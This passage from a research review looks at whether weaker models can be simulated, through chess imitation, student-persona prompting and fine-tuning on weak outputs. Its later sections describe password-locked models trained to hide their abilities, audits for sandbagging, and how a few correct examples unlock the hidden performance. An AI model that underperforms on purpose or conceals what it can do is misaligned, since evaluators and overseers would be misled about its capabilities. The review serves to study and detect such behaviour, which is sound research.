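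Maia also did not reliably match its target's score. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) tested it against real people on Lichess, each time using the network closest to the opponent's rating. Maia performed like a 1251-rated player against opponents rated around 1100, and like a 2138-rated player against those around 2500. It has no network for players above 1999, but that only partly explains its weakness against experts. Zhang and colleagues' own model, Allie, accepts 2500 as an input rating, yet without search it performed at only 2136. Giving Allie search budgets matched to human thinking time removed most of this gap.

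Jacob and colleagues attribute the extra strength at the weak end to averaging. Each weak player makes some mistakes that few others make. A network that always picks the most likely move leaves these out and so plays better than the people it imitates. The same effect may explain why most Maia networks best matched players rated one band above those in their training data. Drawing moves at random according to the network's predicted probabilities could reduce the effect, but it would make the network less likely to match any particular human move.

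### One model for every skill level

The nine Maia networks were trained separately, so the difference between two of them reflects chance variation in training as well as differences in skill. Tang and colleagues give the example of a puzzle rated 1500, in which one move gives checkmate, that Maia 1100 solved but Maia 1700 did not. A researcher comparing the two might wrongly conclude that this kind of checkmate gets harder as players improve.

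Maia-2 replaces the nine networks with a single model that uses skill conditioning. Its inputs are the position and both players' ratings, which are sorted into 11 categories. Each category has its own learned vector, which changes how much weight the model gives to different features of the board. An experimenter can therefore change the rating and see what the model would do in the same position.

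Tang and colleagues tested whether Maia-2's predictions changed sensibly with skill. In 27% of positions, the probability it gave the correct move rose at every step up in rating, compared with about 1% for the original Maia networks. In about 22%, Maia-2 chose a worse move up to some rating and the best move at every rating above it, compared with 17% for the original networks. On the checkmate puzzle, the probability it gave the right move rose steadily from 0.22 at a rating of 1100 to 0.45 at 1900, and it solved the puzzle from 1500 upwards. Its blunder rate also fell smoothly as the rating rose. Changing the player's rating altered up to 22% of moves, while changing the opponent's altered no more than 6%.

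The gain in matching weak players was much smaller. Maia-2 matched 51.7% of moves in the group below 1600, only slightly more than Maia 1100's 51.5%. It averaged 53.3% across the three groups, almost two points above the best single Maia network. A version trained on the original Maia data achieved most of this improvement, so the new design mattered more than the additional games. For an experimenter, Maia-2's main advantage is its consistent series of stand-ins, from weak to strong.

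*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) later introduced Maia-3, which matched 57.1% of human moves in a set of fast games, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Maia-2, which had learned only from slower games. Maia-3 also receives the previous seven positions, which help predict a player's next move.

*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises match rate for ignoring the natural variability of people's decisions. If 60% of weak players make one move and 40% another, an engine that always plays the first gets the best possible match rate but never makes the second. Tang and colleagues partly address this with perplexity. A perplexity of 4 means that a model's prediction is about as uncertain as an even choice among four moves. Maia-2 averaged 4.07, compared with 4.67 for the best original network, so it gave more probability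 to the moves people actually played.

### Would language models behave the same way?

Both attenuation techniques have close counterparts in language models. In chess, the techniques failed to imitate human players, but an attenuated engine may play more like a weaker machine. Leela 2700 agreed with Leela 2200 on 59% of moves but with Maia 1100 on only 54%. The two versions of Leela came from the same generation of the engine, though, so this is weak evidence about a small model trained separately.

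Early checkpoints might also work better for language models than they did for Leela, which wasn't trained on human games. A language model trains on human writing from the start, so its early mistakes may be more human. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 matched 53.7% of human moves when given the game so far, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia networks. As far as they knew, nobody had trained it specifically to play chess. But GPT-3.5 was fully trained, and its high average doesn't show that an early checkpoint would resemble weak players in particular.

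Imitation has also worked in the board game Go. *Matilda* (2026) describes a similar network that predicts human moves at different strengths. However, unlike most stand-ins, the original Maia networks were not made by degrading a strong engine. They learned from human games instead of learning to win, while a large language model trained on a small model's answers already has the abilities it is supposed to lack.

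Move matching cannot show whether such abilities remain. Maia-2's blunders at low ratings do not prove that it lacks the relevant chess concepts, since Jiao and colleagues found that it still represents them at those settings.

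## Does telling a model to do badly make it fail like a weaker one?

Maia-2 learned how players rated 1100 play from millions of real games. When a researcher tells a general language model to answer like a weak pupil, only the prompt guides how many questions it gets wrong, which ones, and what it answers instead. The studies that test this most directly ask models to imitate people, usually schoolchildren, rather than smaller models. They therefore show more about whether a prompt can suppress an ability than about whether one model can pass for another.

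### Does accuracy fall at all?

Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, gave seven models 100 grade-school word problems and ran each test three times. Their prompt described a middle-school pupil who makes careless arithmetic slips, second-guesses each step, counts on their fingers and gets frustrated. It also told the model to make realistic mistakes and mark each one with a comment. They wrote such a detailed prompt because one-sentence prompts asking for an above-average or a below-average student had produced identical outputs.

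The experiment used three versions of the prompt. The zero-shot version contained only the description. The one-shot version added an example of a weak pupil's answer. In the self-refinement version, the model answered from the description, then reviewed whether its answer suited the pupil and revised it. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers.

| Model | No persona | Zero-shot | One-shot | Self-refinement |
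|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0 | 46.3 | 62.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6 | 79.3 | 68.6 | 49.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0 | 74.0 | 93.3 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7 | 75.0 | 68.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6 | 92.0 | 92.7 | 90.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 79.3 | 88.0 | 74.0 |
| o1 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Only three of the seven models lost less than five points under the zero-shot prompt, although Senthil Kumar and colleagues write that most did. The other four lost between 12 and 29 points. The size of a model's drop had little to do with its starting score. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the two weakest models, hardly changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 started with the same score, but Claude lost a quarter of its marks and o1 lost none.

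Claude's zero-shot score of 74.0% is very close to the 75.0% that Llama 3.1 8B got without a persona. By the loosest standard, which requires only equal scores, the prompt turned Claude into a stand-in for a much smaller model. Senthil Kumar and colleagues were not trying to build a stand-in, and they say that realistic student behaviour was not their goal either. They report averages rather than results for each question, so nobody can calculate κ between the two models from their table.

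Claude's score was also sensitive to changes in the prompt. Including the example of a weak pupil's flawed answer raised its accuracy to 93.3%, though one might expect the example to lower it, while asking Claude to revise its answers lowered accuracy to 27.0%. When the prompt also gave the pupil's race, accuracy after revision was between 88% and 91% for all three races tested. Moving the descriptions to after the question also weakened their effect on the models. An experimenter could try many prompts and keep the one that produces the target's score, but a detail irrelevant to mathematics could then change the model's score by 60 points.

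Shorter prompts barely worked in a larger study. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, on questions from a US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test and the two halves of the SAT, a US college admission test. They told each model to answer as a weak, average or strong student but deliberately said little about what that student is like. GPT-5 averaged 95.1% over the four tests without a persona and 94.7% as a weak student.

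Li and colleagues say that accuracy generally moved in the expected direction, usually by less than one point. This overstates the effect of the weak-student prompt, which lowered accuracy in 47 of their 84 combinations of model and test, raised it in 35 and left it unchanged in two. The largest fall was 5.5 points, for Llama 2 13B on the medical exam.

They explain this as a "curse of knowledge", meaning that highly capable models are too strong to fail on command. But weak models did not respond to the prompt either. Llama 2 7B averaged only 43% without a persona and lost 0.4 points with one, the same as GPT-5. The wording of the prompt is a more likely explanation. Of the three models that appear in both studies, two lost far more under the detailed zero-shot prompt than under the short one. GPT-4o lost 18.3 points under the detailed prompt and less than 0.1 under the short one, while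 Llama 3.1 8B lost 28.7 and 0.6. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed little under either. The comparison isn't clean, because the tests also differed, and it may be easier to make a mistake in a written calculation than to pick a wrong option.

If the wording does explain the difference, the detailed prompt may have lowered accuracy mainly because it told the model to make mistakes. That is a different task from answering as someone who knows less, because the model must choose where to make the mistakes. A pupil who can't carry digits, for example, gets 47 + 38 wrong without intending to.

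Neither study includes a model from 2026. Newer models may follow such instructions better, or they may be even more likely to correct themselves, as o1 did.

### Hesitant answers that are still correct

o1 did follow its instructions to some extent, since it wrote like a struggling pupil before giving the right answer. Senthil Kumar and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare each model's answers as a weak pupil with its answers as a strong one, and rate the contrast in reasoning and manner from 1 (none) to 3 (strong). These ratings correlated fairly well with human ratings (0.77). Under the zero-shot prompt, o1 averaged 2.7, the same as Llama 3.1 70B, which had lost 12 points of accuracy.

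The o1 model did this by correcting itself. Of the comments it added to mark its own mistakes, 37% marked careless slips, such as a wrong sum. But it then noticed the slip, reworked the step and finished correctly. Senthil Kumar and colleagues saw the same pattern in other models, and suggest that training models to reflect on errors causes it. Such a model would be a very poor stand-in for a weak supervisor in an experiment, because its transcripts would look like a weak supervisor's but nearly all of its labels would be correct.

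A smaller model did something similar on a multiple-choice test. In an example from *Take Out Your Calculators*, Llama 3.1 8B played a pupil of the lowest skill level and had to choose the expression that does not equal 2 × 5 × 8. It calculated the product as 40 instead of 80 but still chose the correct option.

Mistakes in the written reasoning are therefore poor evidence that a prompt has worked, and researchers should score the final answers separately. A model can also reason correctly throughout and change only its last line. It will then get the desired score, but anything that learns from its reasoning will be learning from expert-level work.

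### Do prompted models fail the right questions?

The same study provides the best evidence that prompting can reproduce a human difficulty profile. Its 631 questions come from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US government programme that publishes the percentage of pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12 who answered each question correctly. For every question, the researchers prompted a model to answer as 300 pupils, of whom 75 were "Below Basic", 105 "Basic", 75 "Proficient" and 45 "Advanced". The prompt defined the skill level and told the model to forget completely that it was an AI. The researchers correlated the simulated success rates with the real ones.

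Averaging three models from Google's Gemma family gave the best correlations, of up to 0.82. Single models reached at most 0.70, 0.72 and 0.78 in grades 4, 8 and 12. Having models play the pupils worked far better than asking them what percentage of pupils would get each question right, which gave correlations between −0.14 and 0.14. GPT-4o's estimates were little better.

The correlation can be high even if every simulated pupil scores 20 points too high, because it only measures whether the same questions are relatively hard for the model and for real pupils. The comparison also pools all four skill levels, so it doesn't show that simulated "Below Basic" pupils fail the same questions as real ones. And the low match on wrong options showed that even when a model misses the same questions as real pupils, it usually picks different wrong answers.

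The result may depend on the test as well. Gemma 2 9B's correlation with real pupils was 0.31 on 150 mathematics questions from Eedi, a British education company, compared with 0.61 on the US questions for grade 8, a similar age group.

The pupils' names also affected the results, although names don't indicate mathematical skill. In classes of 50 simulated pupils who differed in skill but shared a first name, Gemma 2 9B's grade 12 correlation ranged from 0.48 when every pupil was called Eun to 0.77 when every pupil was called Inaaya. Giving the pupils varied names improved the results in all three grades. The researchers could not tell whether more specific prompts, stereotypes attached to the names or something else caused this, and anyone building a stand-in would have to consider all of these possibilities.

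The study claims that models with weaker mathematics simulate pupils better, but its results for individual models make this doubtful. If the claim were true in general, the best starting point for a stand-in would be a model already close to the target. In the table below, "own accuracy" is the model's score when it answers normally, and the other columns give its correlation with real pupils when it plays them.

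| Model | Own accuracy | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93% | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 4B | 93% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The apparent advantage of weak models arises because the Gemma models were mostly less accurate than the Llama and Qwen models and also better at playing pupils. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B are almost equally good at the questions, but their correlations are about 0.3 apart. Within a family, being better at mathematics seems to have helped or made little difference. Gemma 3 4B, the weakest model, simulated pupils less well than the larger Gemma models, and Llama's larger model beat its smaller one in every grade.

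It is unclear why Gemma did better. The role may have affected which option its models chose, whereas with Llama 3.1 8B it often seems to have affected only the explanation. If so, researchers choosing a model to prompt should test how well it stays in role rather than assume that a weak model will be good enough.

Some questions may also be hard for both pupils and models, even when the models aren't pretending to be weaker. Li and colleagues recorded which of their 21 models answered each question correctly and used this to estimate how hard the question was for models. The rank correlation between these estimates and difficulty for people was between 0.13 and 0.39, depending on the test. It was lowest for the medical exam, where more than 90% of the models solved 70% of the questions in the hardest third for people. Models that get nearly everything right provide little information about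 which questions a person would fail.

Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, got a little more information about question difficulty from models that answered normally. They recorded the probability that each of 13 models gave to the correct option, not just whether the model answered correctly. The best single model's probabilities had a rank correlation of 0.33 with human difficulty on the same medical exam and 0.39 on an exam for physician assistants. The most informative models were not always the largest.

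A capable model that finds the hard questions easy has to judge which ones a weaker person would miss. Li and colleagues tested this judgement by showing models each question with its answer and asking how difficult students would find it. GPT-4.1 did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 scored 0.34. Averaging GPT-5's estimates over several student personas raised its correlation to 0.47, but they attribute the gain to noise cancelling out rather than to successful simulation. Xiong and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, for similar ratings and found rank correlations of 0.44 on the medical exam and 0.49 on the physician assistants' exam. A model that used estimates this accurate to choose which questions to miss would choose many of the wrong ones, and its difficulty profile would probably be too flat.

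Part of the problem is that a prompt leaves the model to decide what a word like "Basic" means. Ormerod (2026), in *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, sets the meaning through training instead. He divides students into 20 ability ranges, labelled from "Critical" to "Exemplary", and fine-tunes Qwen3 models to give each multiple-choice option the probability that students in the labelled range would choose it. This is skill conditioning, as in Maia-2, and both methods need records of what people at each level chose.

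### Does a simulated misconception survive feedback?

A prompted model may give the intended wrong answer and still have the correct method available. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tests for this by having a teacher respond to the mistake. Each test starts with a problem, a wrong answer and the misconception that explains it. The model plays a pupil who has given that answer, and the teacher's feedback comes in three kinds.

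Suppose the pupil answers 75 to 47 + 38. Targeted feedback addresses the pupil's actual misconception, for example by pointing out that 7 and 8 make 15 and asking where the ten should go. Misaligned feedback addresses a different but plausible misconception, such as writing the numbers in the wrong columns. Generic feedback is always "That's not the right answer. Can you try again?" Targeted feedback should help a pupil who doesn't know how to carry, but the other two kinds give that pupil no reason to arrive at 85.

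Do and colleagues measure how often the model switches to the correct answer after each kind. They call these rates F_T, F_M and F_G, for targeted, misaligned and generic feedback, and combine them in the Selective Flip Score (SFS):

SFS = F_T − (F_M + F_G) / 2

A pupil who always corrects the answer after targeted feedback and never otherwise would score 1, while a model that solves the problem again from scratch whenever someone objects would score about 0.

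They tested seven models on Malrule and Eedi, two collections of mathematics problems with labelled misconceptions. The table shows how four of the models did on Malrule with the basic prompt.

| Model | F_T | F_M | F_G | SFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

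A second prompt told the model to consider whether the feedback connected to how it had actually approached the problem. Scores were similar for both prompts and both collections, between 0.08 and 0.14 for the Llama models and between 0.00 and 0.02 for the other five.

In one example, a pupil had answered 13 when asked to solve |x + 1| = −14. The equation has no solution, because an absolute value is never negative. The misaligned feedback contained only a warning against splitting up the expression between the bars. A reasoning version of Qwen3 nevertheless replied that it had forgotten that absolute values can't be negative, and corrected its answer. That idea wasn't in the feedback, so the model must have drawn on its own knowledge.

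Do and colleagues call this behaviour sycophantic, although models rarely just gave in. Most corrections came with a plausible explanation, as in the example. A tutor practising on such a pupil would see it appear to learn after almost any comment, including a wrong diagnosis.

One objection is that the prompt told the models only that they were students who believed the given answer was correct, not which misconception they held. Several misconceptions can produce the same wrong answer, so even a model that role-plays well might not know which feedback should help. This weakens the comparison between targeted and misaligned feedback, but not the result for generic feedback. A pupil with any real misconception would be unlikely to find the correct method just from hearing "That's not the right answer", which contains no mathematics, but GPT-OSS-120B did so 93% of the time.

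Do and colleagues also ran a version in which the model first had to explain the wrong answer in a sentence. Several of the stronger models gave coherent explanations that fitted the intended misconception, so they could work out what the pupil was thinking, but their SFS stayed low. A more direct answer to the objection would be to state the misconception in the prompt, tell the model to keep it until feedback addresses it, and repeat the test.

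The comparison with pupils also lacks a baseline, because Do and colleagues report no SFS for real pupils. Real pupils sometimes make a careless slip and correct it as soon as someone tells them to look again, so they might score well below 1. Still, it is hard to believe that most would recover from a misconception after nine out of ten uninformative messages.

The finding that more capable models scored lower is partly a result of how the score is calculated. Do and colleagues measure capability by F_G, the success rate after generic feedback, but the formula for SFS subtracts half of F_G, so a higher F_G automatically lowers the score. The differences between models in the table still fit their explanation that a better problem-solver can recover the right answer with less help.

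### Training a model to keep its misconception

Fine-tuning worked much better than prompting. Do and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write examples of the desired behaviour, in which the pupil corrects the answer after targeted feedback and otherwise defends it, repeats it or expresses confusion. They trained two small models on several thousand of these examples. Qwen3 4B's SFS rose by 0.555 on Malrule and 0.250 on Eedi, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose by 0.447 and 0.090.

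They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own responses. After targeted feedback, the model got 1 point for switching to the correct answer and −1 for not doing so. After misaligned or generic feedback, it got −0.5 for switching and 0.5 for not switching. If the three kinds are equally common, the average reward is

(1/3)(2F_T − 1) + (1/3)(0.5 − F_M) + (1/3)(0.5 − F_G) = (2/3) × SFS

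so the training directly rewards a higher SFS. In three of the four combinations of model and collection, it made the model more responsive to targeted feedback without making it more responsive to misaligned feedback.

These gains weaken the objection that the models weren't given the misconception. As far as the described set-up shows, the trained models still had to infer it from the problem and the wrong answer, so those were enough for a model to respond selectively after training.

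However, the generic feedback was always the same sentence, so a model could easily learn to stop correcting itself after that sentence without understanding anything about misconceptions. This alone would raise SFS by half of the original F_G. For Qwen3 4B, it could account for about 0.47 of the 0.555 gain on Malrule and the whole gain on Eedi. Only the rest of the Malrule gain, and a larger remainder of about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 8B, must reflect a better response to the content of the feedback. The models also improved on the collection they had not trained on, but the generic sentence was the same there, so the same shortcut could have helped.

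Even a perfect SFS would not show that the model had lost the ability to solve the problem. To respond as trained, it must identify which misconception produced the answer, determine whether the teacher has addressed it, and then give the correct solution at the right moment. A pupil who gives 75 for 47 + 38 can't do the first two. The hint teaches the pupil something new, but only cues the model to use a method it already had. Do and colleagues acknowledge that SFS measures behaviour rather than underlying beliefs.

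That may be enough for people practising tutoring, who need a simulated pupil that reacts believably to good and bad explanations. It would be riskier in an experiment that gives the model new incentives, because the model still has the correct method and has only been trained when to use it.

### Telling a model to forget

Telling a model to act as if it doesn't know certain facts fails in a similar way. The date prompts in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* mostly stopped models from stating later facts, but not from using them. Likewise, a model playing a pupil will state the wrong answer it has been given, then use the correct method as soon as a teacher objects.

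Longer reasoning seems to have helped models follow the date prompts, but on the word problems it kept o1's final answers correct. A likely reason is that a model can check each fact in its reasoning against a date and discard those that are too recent. The word problems had no such rule for deciding which steps the pupil would know, and o1 removed more of its deliberate errors the more it checked its steps.

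A specific rule, such as "never carry a ten into the next column", might therefore make prompted weakness more reliable than "be bad at maths", because it gives the model something definite to check. The experimenter could also predict every wrong answer in advance and count how often the model departs from those predictions. But this only works if someone can write down the target's weakness. For most small models, nobody has such a description, only a record of their answers.

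## Does training on a weaker system's outputs copy its mistakes?

A strong model can be trained to imitate a small model from a record of the small model's answers, even when nobody can explain why the small model fails. Whether the strong model will make the same mistakes on new questions depends partly on whether those mistakes follow a rule. For example, if the small model never carries digits when adding, the strong model can learn this from past answers and make the same mistake on new sums. But when the errors follow no rule, the strong model can't predict new ones from past answers.

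### Making a password-locked model

Greenblatt and colleagues trained strong models on weak models' answers to hide the strong models' abilities, then tried to recover those abilities. They used versions of DeepSeek 7B as the strong models and Pythia-1B as the weak model for writing code, finding faults in code and solving competition mathematics problems. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and professional subjects, the strong model was Mistral-7B and the weak model was Pythia-7B.

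1. Where necessary, they fine-tuned the strong model to do the task better, so that the hidden ability would be as good as possible. For code, they used GPT-4's solutions. For MMLU, they simply used the test's correct answers in place of a strong model's.
2. They fine-tuned the weak model to imitate the strong one. It remained much worse, but it now attempted the problems.
3. They had both models answer the same problems. They paired each weak answer with the plain problem, and each strong answer with the same problem with a password before and after it. The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!"
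4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original strong model on both sets together. They went through the problems eight times and collected new answers from both models before each pass.

Half of the training set would teach the model to answer 75 for 47 + 38, and the other half would teach it to answer 85 when the password is present. In 80% of the weak examples, the prompt included a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish, presumably to stop the model from unlocking in response to any odd sentence.

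The second step changes the target system, so even a perfect imitation would copy a version of Pythia that had already trained on the strong model's answers. That version's mistakes may differ from those of the original Pythia.

### Does the locked model make the weak model's mistakes?

Greenblatt and colleagues report only correctness, the share of problems for which a model's most likely answer is right. They do not compare the locked model's answers with Pythia's problem by problem, so nobody can calculate κ from their results. Their experiment did not need this comparison, but without it we can't tell whether the strong model in this best-known example of imitating a weak one made the same mistakes as the weak model or only got worse overall.

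Two side results from Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a weaker system's outputs copies its mistakes only partly. When they trained locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a model of intermediate strength, the locked models became more accurate than Llama 7B. The researchers suggest that fully imitating Llama, errors included, may be too hard for a locked model. They also trained locked models on a few more answers from the weak model. On two of the four tasks, this slightly raised the locked models' accuracy, making them less like the weak model.

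Some password-locked models don't imitate a weaker system. For its fine-tuned lock, *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) trains a model to answer correctly with the password and wrongly without it. If that training works well, the locked model will score below chance on a multiple-choice test, unlike a genuinely weak one.

Imitation at least produces more natural failures than instructions do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team hid abilities in 70-billion-parameter models while another team looked for the underperforming models. These models were harder to detect when they had learned from a real weaker model's outputs than when they had learned from answers written under instructions to do badly. Taylor and colleagues also cite van der Weij and colleagues (2024) as evidence that leading models can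 adjust their performance to approximate less capable systems, though a model can do this without making the same mistakes as the weaker system.

When a model scores lower after fine-tuning on a weaker system's outputs, the weaker system's mistakes may not be the cause. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on responses rewritten by either GPT-4.1 or Qwen itself. Qwen's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell less when it trained on its own rewrites. GPT-4.1 is the stronger teacher, so the unfamiliar style of the text seems to matter more than the teacher's ability.

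Some of the accuracy DeepSeek loses when trained on Pythia's answers could be damage of this kind. A researcher could check by training a second copy of DeepSeek on the same number of answers from an unrelated, equally strong model. If the second copy also loses accuracy, at least that much of the first copy's loss is not due to Pythia's weakness.

### How imitation averages out mistakes

Whether a model copies a weaker system's mistake depends partly on a setting called temperature. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. At temperature 1, the software picks according to those probabilities. At any other temperature τ, it first raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. As τ approaches 0, the probability of picking the most likely option approaches 1.

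Two small models could both get 60 of the 100 sums right but make different kinds of mistakes. One is the model that cannot carry. The other has a 40% chance of failing any sum, and when it fails it gives a random wrong answer. A strong model that imitates the first perfectly will answer 75 to 47 + 38 at any temperature. A strong model that imitates the second will give the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and divide the rest among many wrong answers. It will score about 60 at temperature 1, but 100 near temperature 0.

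Greenblatt and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they tried to lock a model by training it to produce uniformly random text. The lock worked poorly. They scored each model at temperature 0, so even a slight remaining preference for the correct answer was enough to make the model output it.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, showed that the same averaging can make a chess model stronger than the people it learned from. They explain this as a majority vote. Suppose three players face four positions. In positions A, B and C, a different player makes a mistake each time, so the majority still picks the right move. In position D, all three make the same wrong move, so the majority vote is wrong too.

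| Position | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Most common move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| B | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| C | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| D | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Total right | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A model trained on all three players gives the right move a probability of two thirds in each of positions A, B and C. At temperature 1, it therefore plays the right move in two of the four positions on average, the same as each player. At temperature 0.5, its chance of playing the right move in each of the first three positions rises to 80%, and at 0.25 to 94%. In position D, it gives the shared mistake a probability of 1, so lowering the temperature has no effect.

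Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove the general result for a perfect imitator whose teachers all contribute equally to every situation. At temperature 1, the imitator's score is the average of its teachers' scores, so it cannot beat the best of them. At a low enough temperature, it can beat the best teacher if the teachers' most common choice is better than that teacher's play. One teacher is enough if it plays correctly apart from random mistakes. A stand-in trained on a single small model can therefore be stronger than its target.

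Three 50-million-parameter language models were trained on written records of Lichess games, without being given a board or the rules. The first model's data included only games by players rated up to 1000, the second's up to 1300 and the third's up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models played at a rating of about 1500, well above any player in their training data. The third did not outperform the players in its training data.

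They suggest that players near 1500 vary less in their mistakes, which leaves less to average out. They found that the recorded moves did become less varied as the rating limit rose, but they could measure this only in common positions, mostly from openings and endgames. A simpler possible explanation is that all three models stopped near 1500 because a network of this size can't play better without seeing the board.

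Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. Avoiding one bad blunder can decide a game. A low-temperature imitation of a weak player may therefore keep the player's habits but not the occasional blunders that make the player weak. Jacob and colleagues gave the same explanation for the extra strength of the Maia chess networks.

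In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with facts instead of chess moves. They invented a world of fictional people and places, and created simulated experts who each believed some true and some false claims about it. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on text from these experts. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'. The correct answer could still be the most common one when most experts were wrong, because their wrong beliefs were scattered over many alternatives.

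Voting doesn't remove shared misconceptions, but Abreu and colleagues found that a model can sometimes avoid them when each expert writes mostly about what they know, because correct claims about a topic then outnumber the common mistakes. In one test, each expert knew only 1% of the facts, yet the model was nearly perfectly accurate when there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects. A researcher who pools answers from several small models to get more training data therefore risks building a stand-in that is better than any of them.

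The models in these chess and fiction experiments had not already learned the right answers. A strong language model usually has, so it can also depart from its teacher by giving those answers. In weak-to-strong training, larger students copied fewer of their weak supervisor's errors. Password-locking may prevent some of these departures because the other half of the training set shows the model when to use its better answers, which makes it less likely to mix them into the weak ones.

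For a stand-in, temperature 1 is usually the safer choice because it preserves how often the target makes each kind of mistake. The experimenter should also run the target at the temperature it would have in the experiment, both when collecting the training answers and when measuring κ, because a mismatch could look like a failure of imitation.

### Training in particular mistakes

Instead of copying whatever a weaker system does, researchers can write the mistakes into the training data themselves. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, began with errors that a model really makes. They collected 601 wrong solutions to school word problems from OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, and sorted them into six types:

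- an arithmetic slip
- an invented number
- the wrong operation
- a number from the problem used in the wrong place
- an unnecessary step
- a missing step

These types covered 93.5% of the wrong solutions. A program then inserted one type of error at a time into correct solutions and carried its effect through to the final answer. In some versions, Misra and colleagues made only the reasoning or only the final answer wrong.

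As the share of corrupted solutions rose from none to all, average accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 43.61% to 13.80%, with a problem counted as solved if either of two attempts was right. Raising the share of corrupted examples is therefore a convenient way to lower a model's score, but a lower score does not show that the model learned the intended mistake. A model trained on solutions that use the wrong operation could also have started making arithmetic slips. To check, a researcher would have to classify the new errors as carefully as Misra and colleagues classified the original 601.

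*Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) gives a small example of errors passing from training data to a model. Every error the fine-tuned model made in the checks also appeared in its machine-written training data. But this result comes from a single training run, and the paper did not test whether the model was more reliable on topics where the data was correct.

In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) tested whether a model could give the specific wrong answer that a stated misconception produces. They first use Llama 3.1 8B to generate plausible wrong answers to a mathematics question. In one example, the wrong answer is 17 for the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10. The model then proposes a misconception that would explain the answer, such as thinking that the range is the largest number, and simulates a pupil with that misconception. If the simulated pupil also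 answers 17, the misconception probably explains the answer, so the example gets more weight in training. They then fine-tune the model on the examples and repeat the cycle.

Ross and Andreas tested the resulting models on Eedi's questions with labelled misconceptions. Llama chose the intended wrong option 40.83% of the time before training, and the best trained version did so 44.43% of the time. With four options, a model that avoids the correct answer and otherwise guesses would get 33%. The improvement is small, and the best version still missed the intended option more than half the time.

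Larger models did better without any of this training. GPT-4o chose the intended option 64.1% of the time and GPT-4.1 66.3%. Both also solved far more of the questions when answering normally. Working out which answer a misconception produces takes mathematical skill, so being bad at mathematics doesn't help a model do it.

One likely reason for the small gain is that the training examples contained only errors that Llama could already generate, not real pupils' errors. *PS$^2$* (2026) similarly uses generated conceptual and procedural errors instead of real responses to build a low-ability simulated student. Such methods are useful when there is no record of the target's responses, but if there is one, imitation has the advantage of training on mistakes the target actually made.

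### How easily the ability returns

Greenblatt and colleagues tried to unlock their models without the password by fine-tuning each one on correct answers to a few problems. When the task required a long answer, such as a program or a worked mathematical solution, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred examples, perhaps because each one teaches the model only one letter. Taylor and colleagues likewise restored full performance in all their underperforming models with one correct example of the test.

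One example cannot teach a model to program. The model must already have had the ability, and training on the example led the model to use it. A small model trained on the same example would gain almost nothing.

Fine-tuning also restored the model's ability on problems unlike the training examples. After fine-tuning on 512 solutions from one branch of mathematics, such as geometry, the locked model recovered just as well on the other branches. Training on problems of one difficulty level restored performance at other levels. Transfer on MMLU was less even across subjects. In models with a separate password for each subject area, training on correct answers in one area still unlocked the others.

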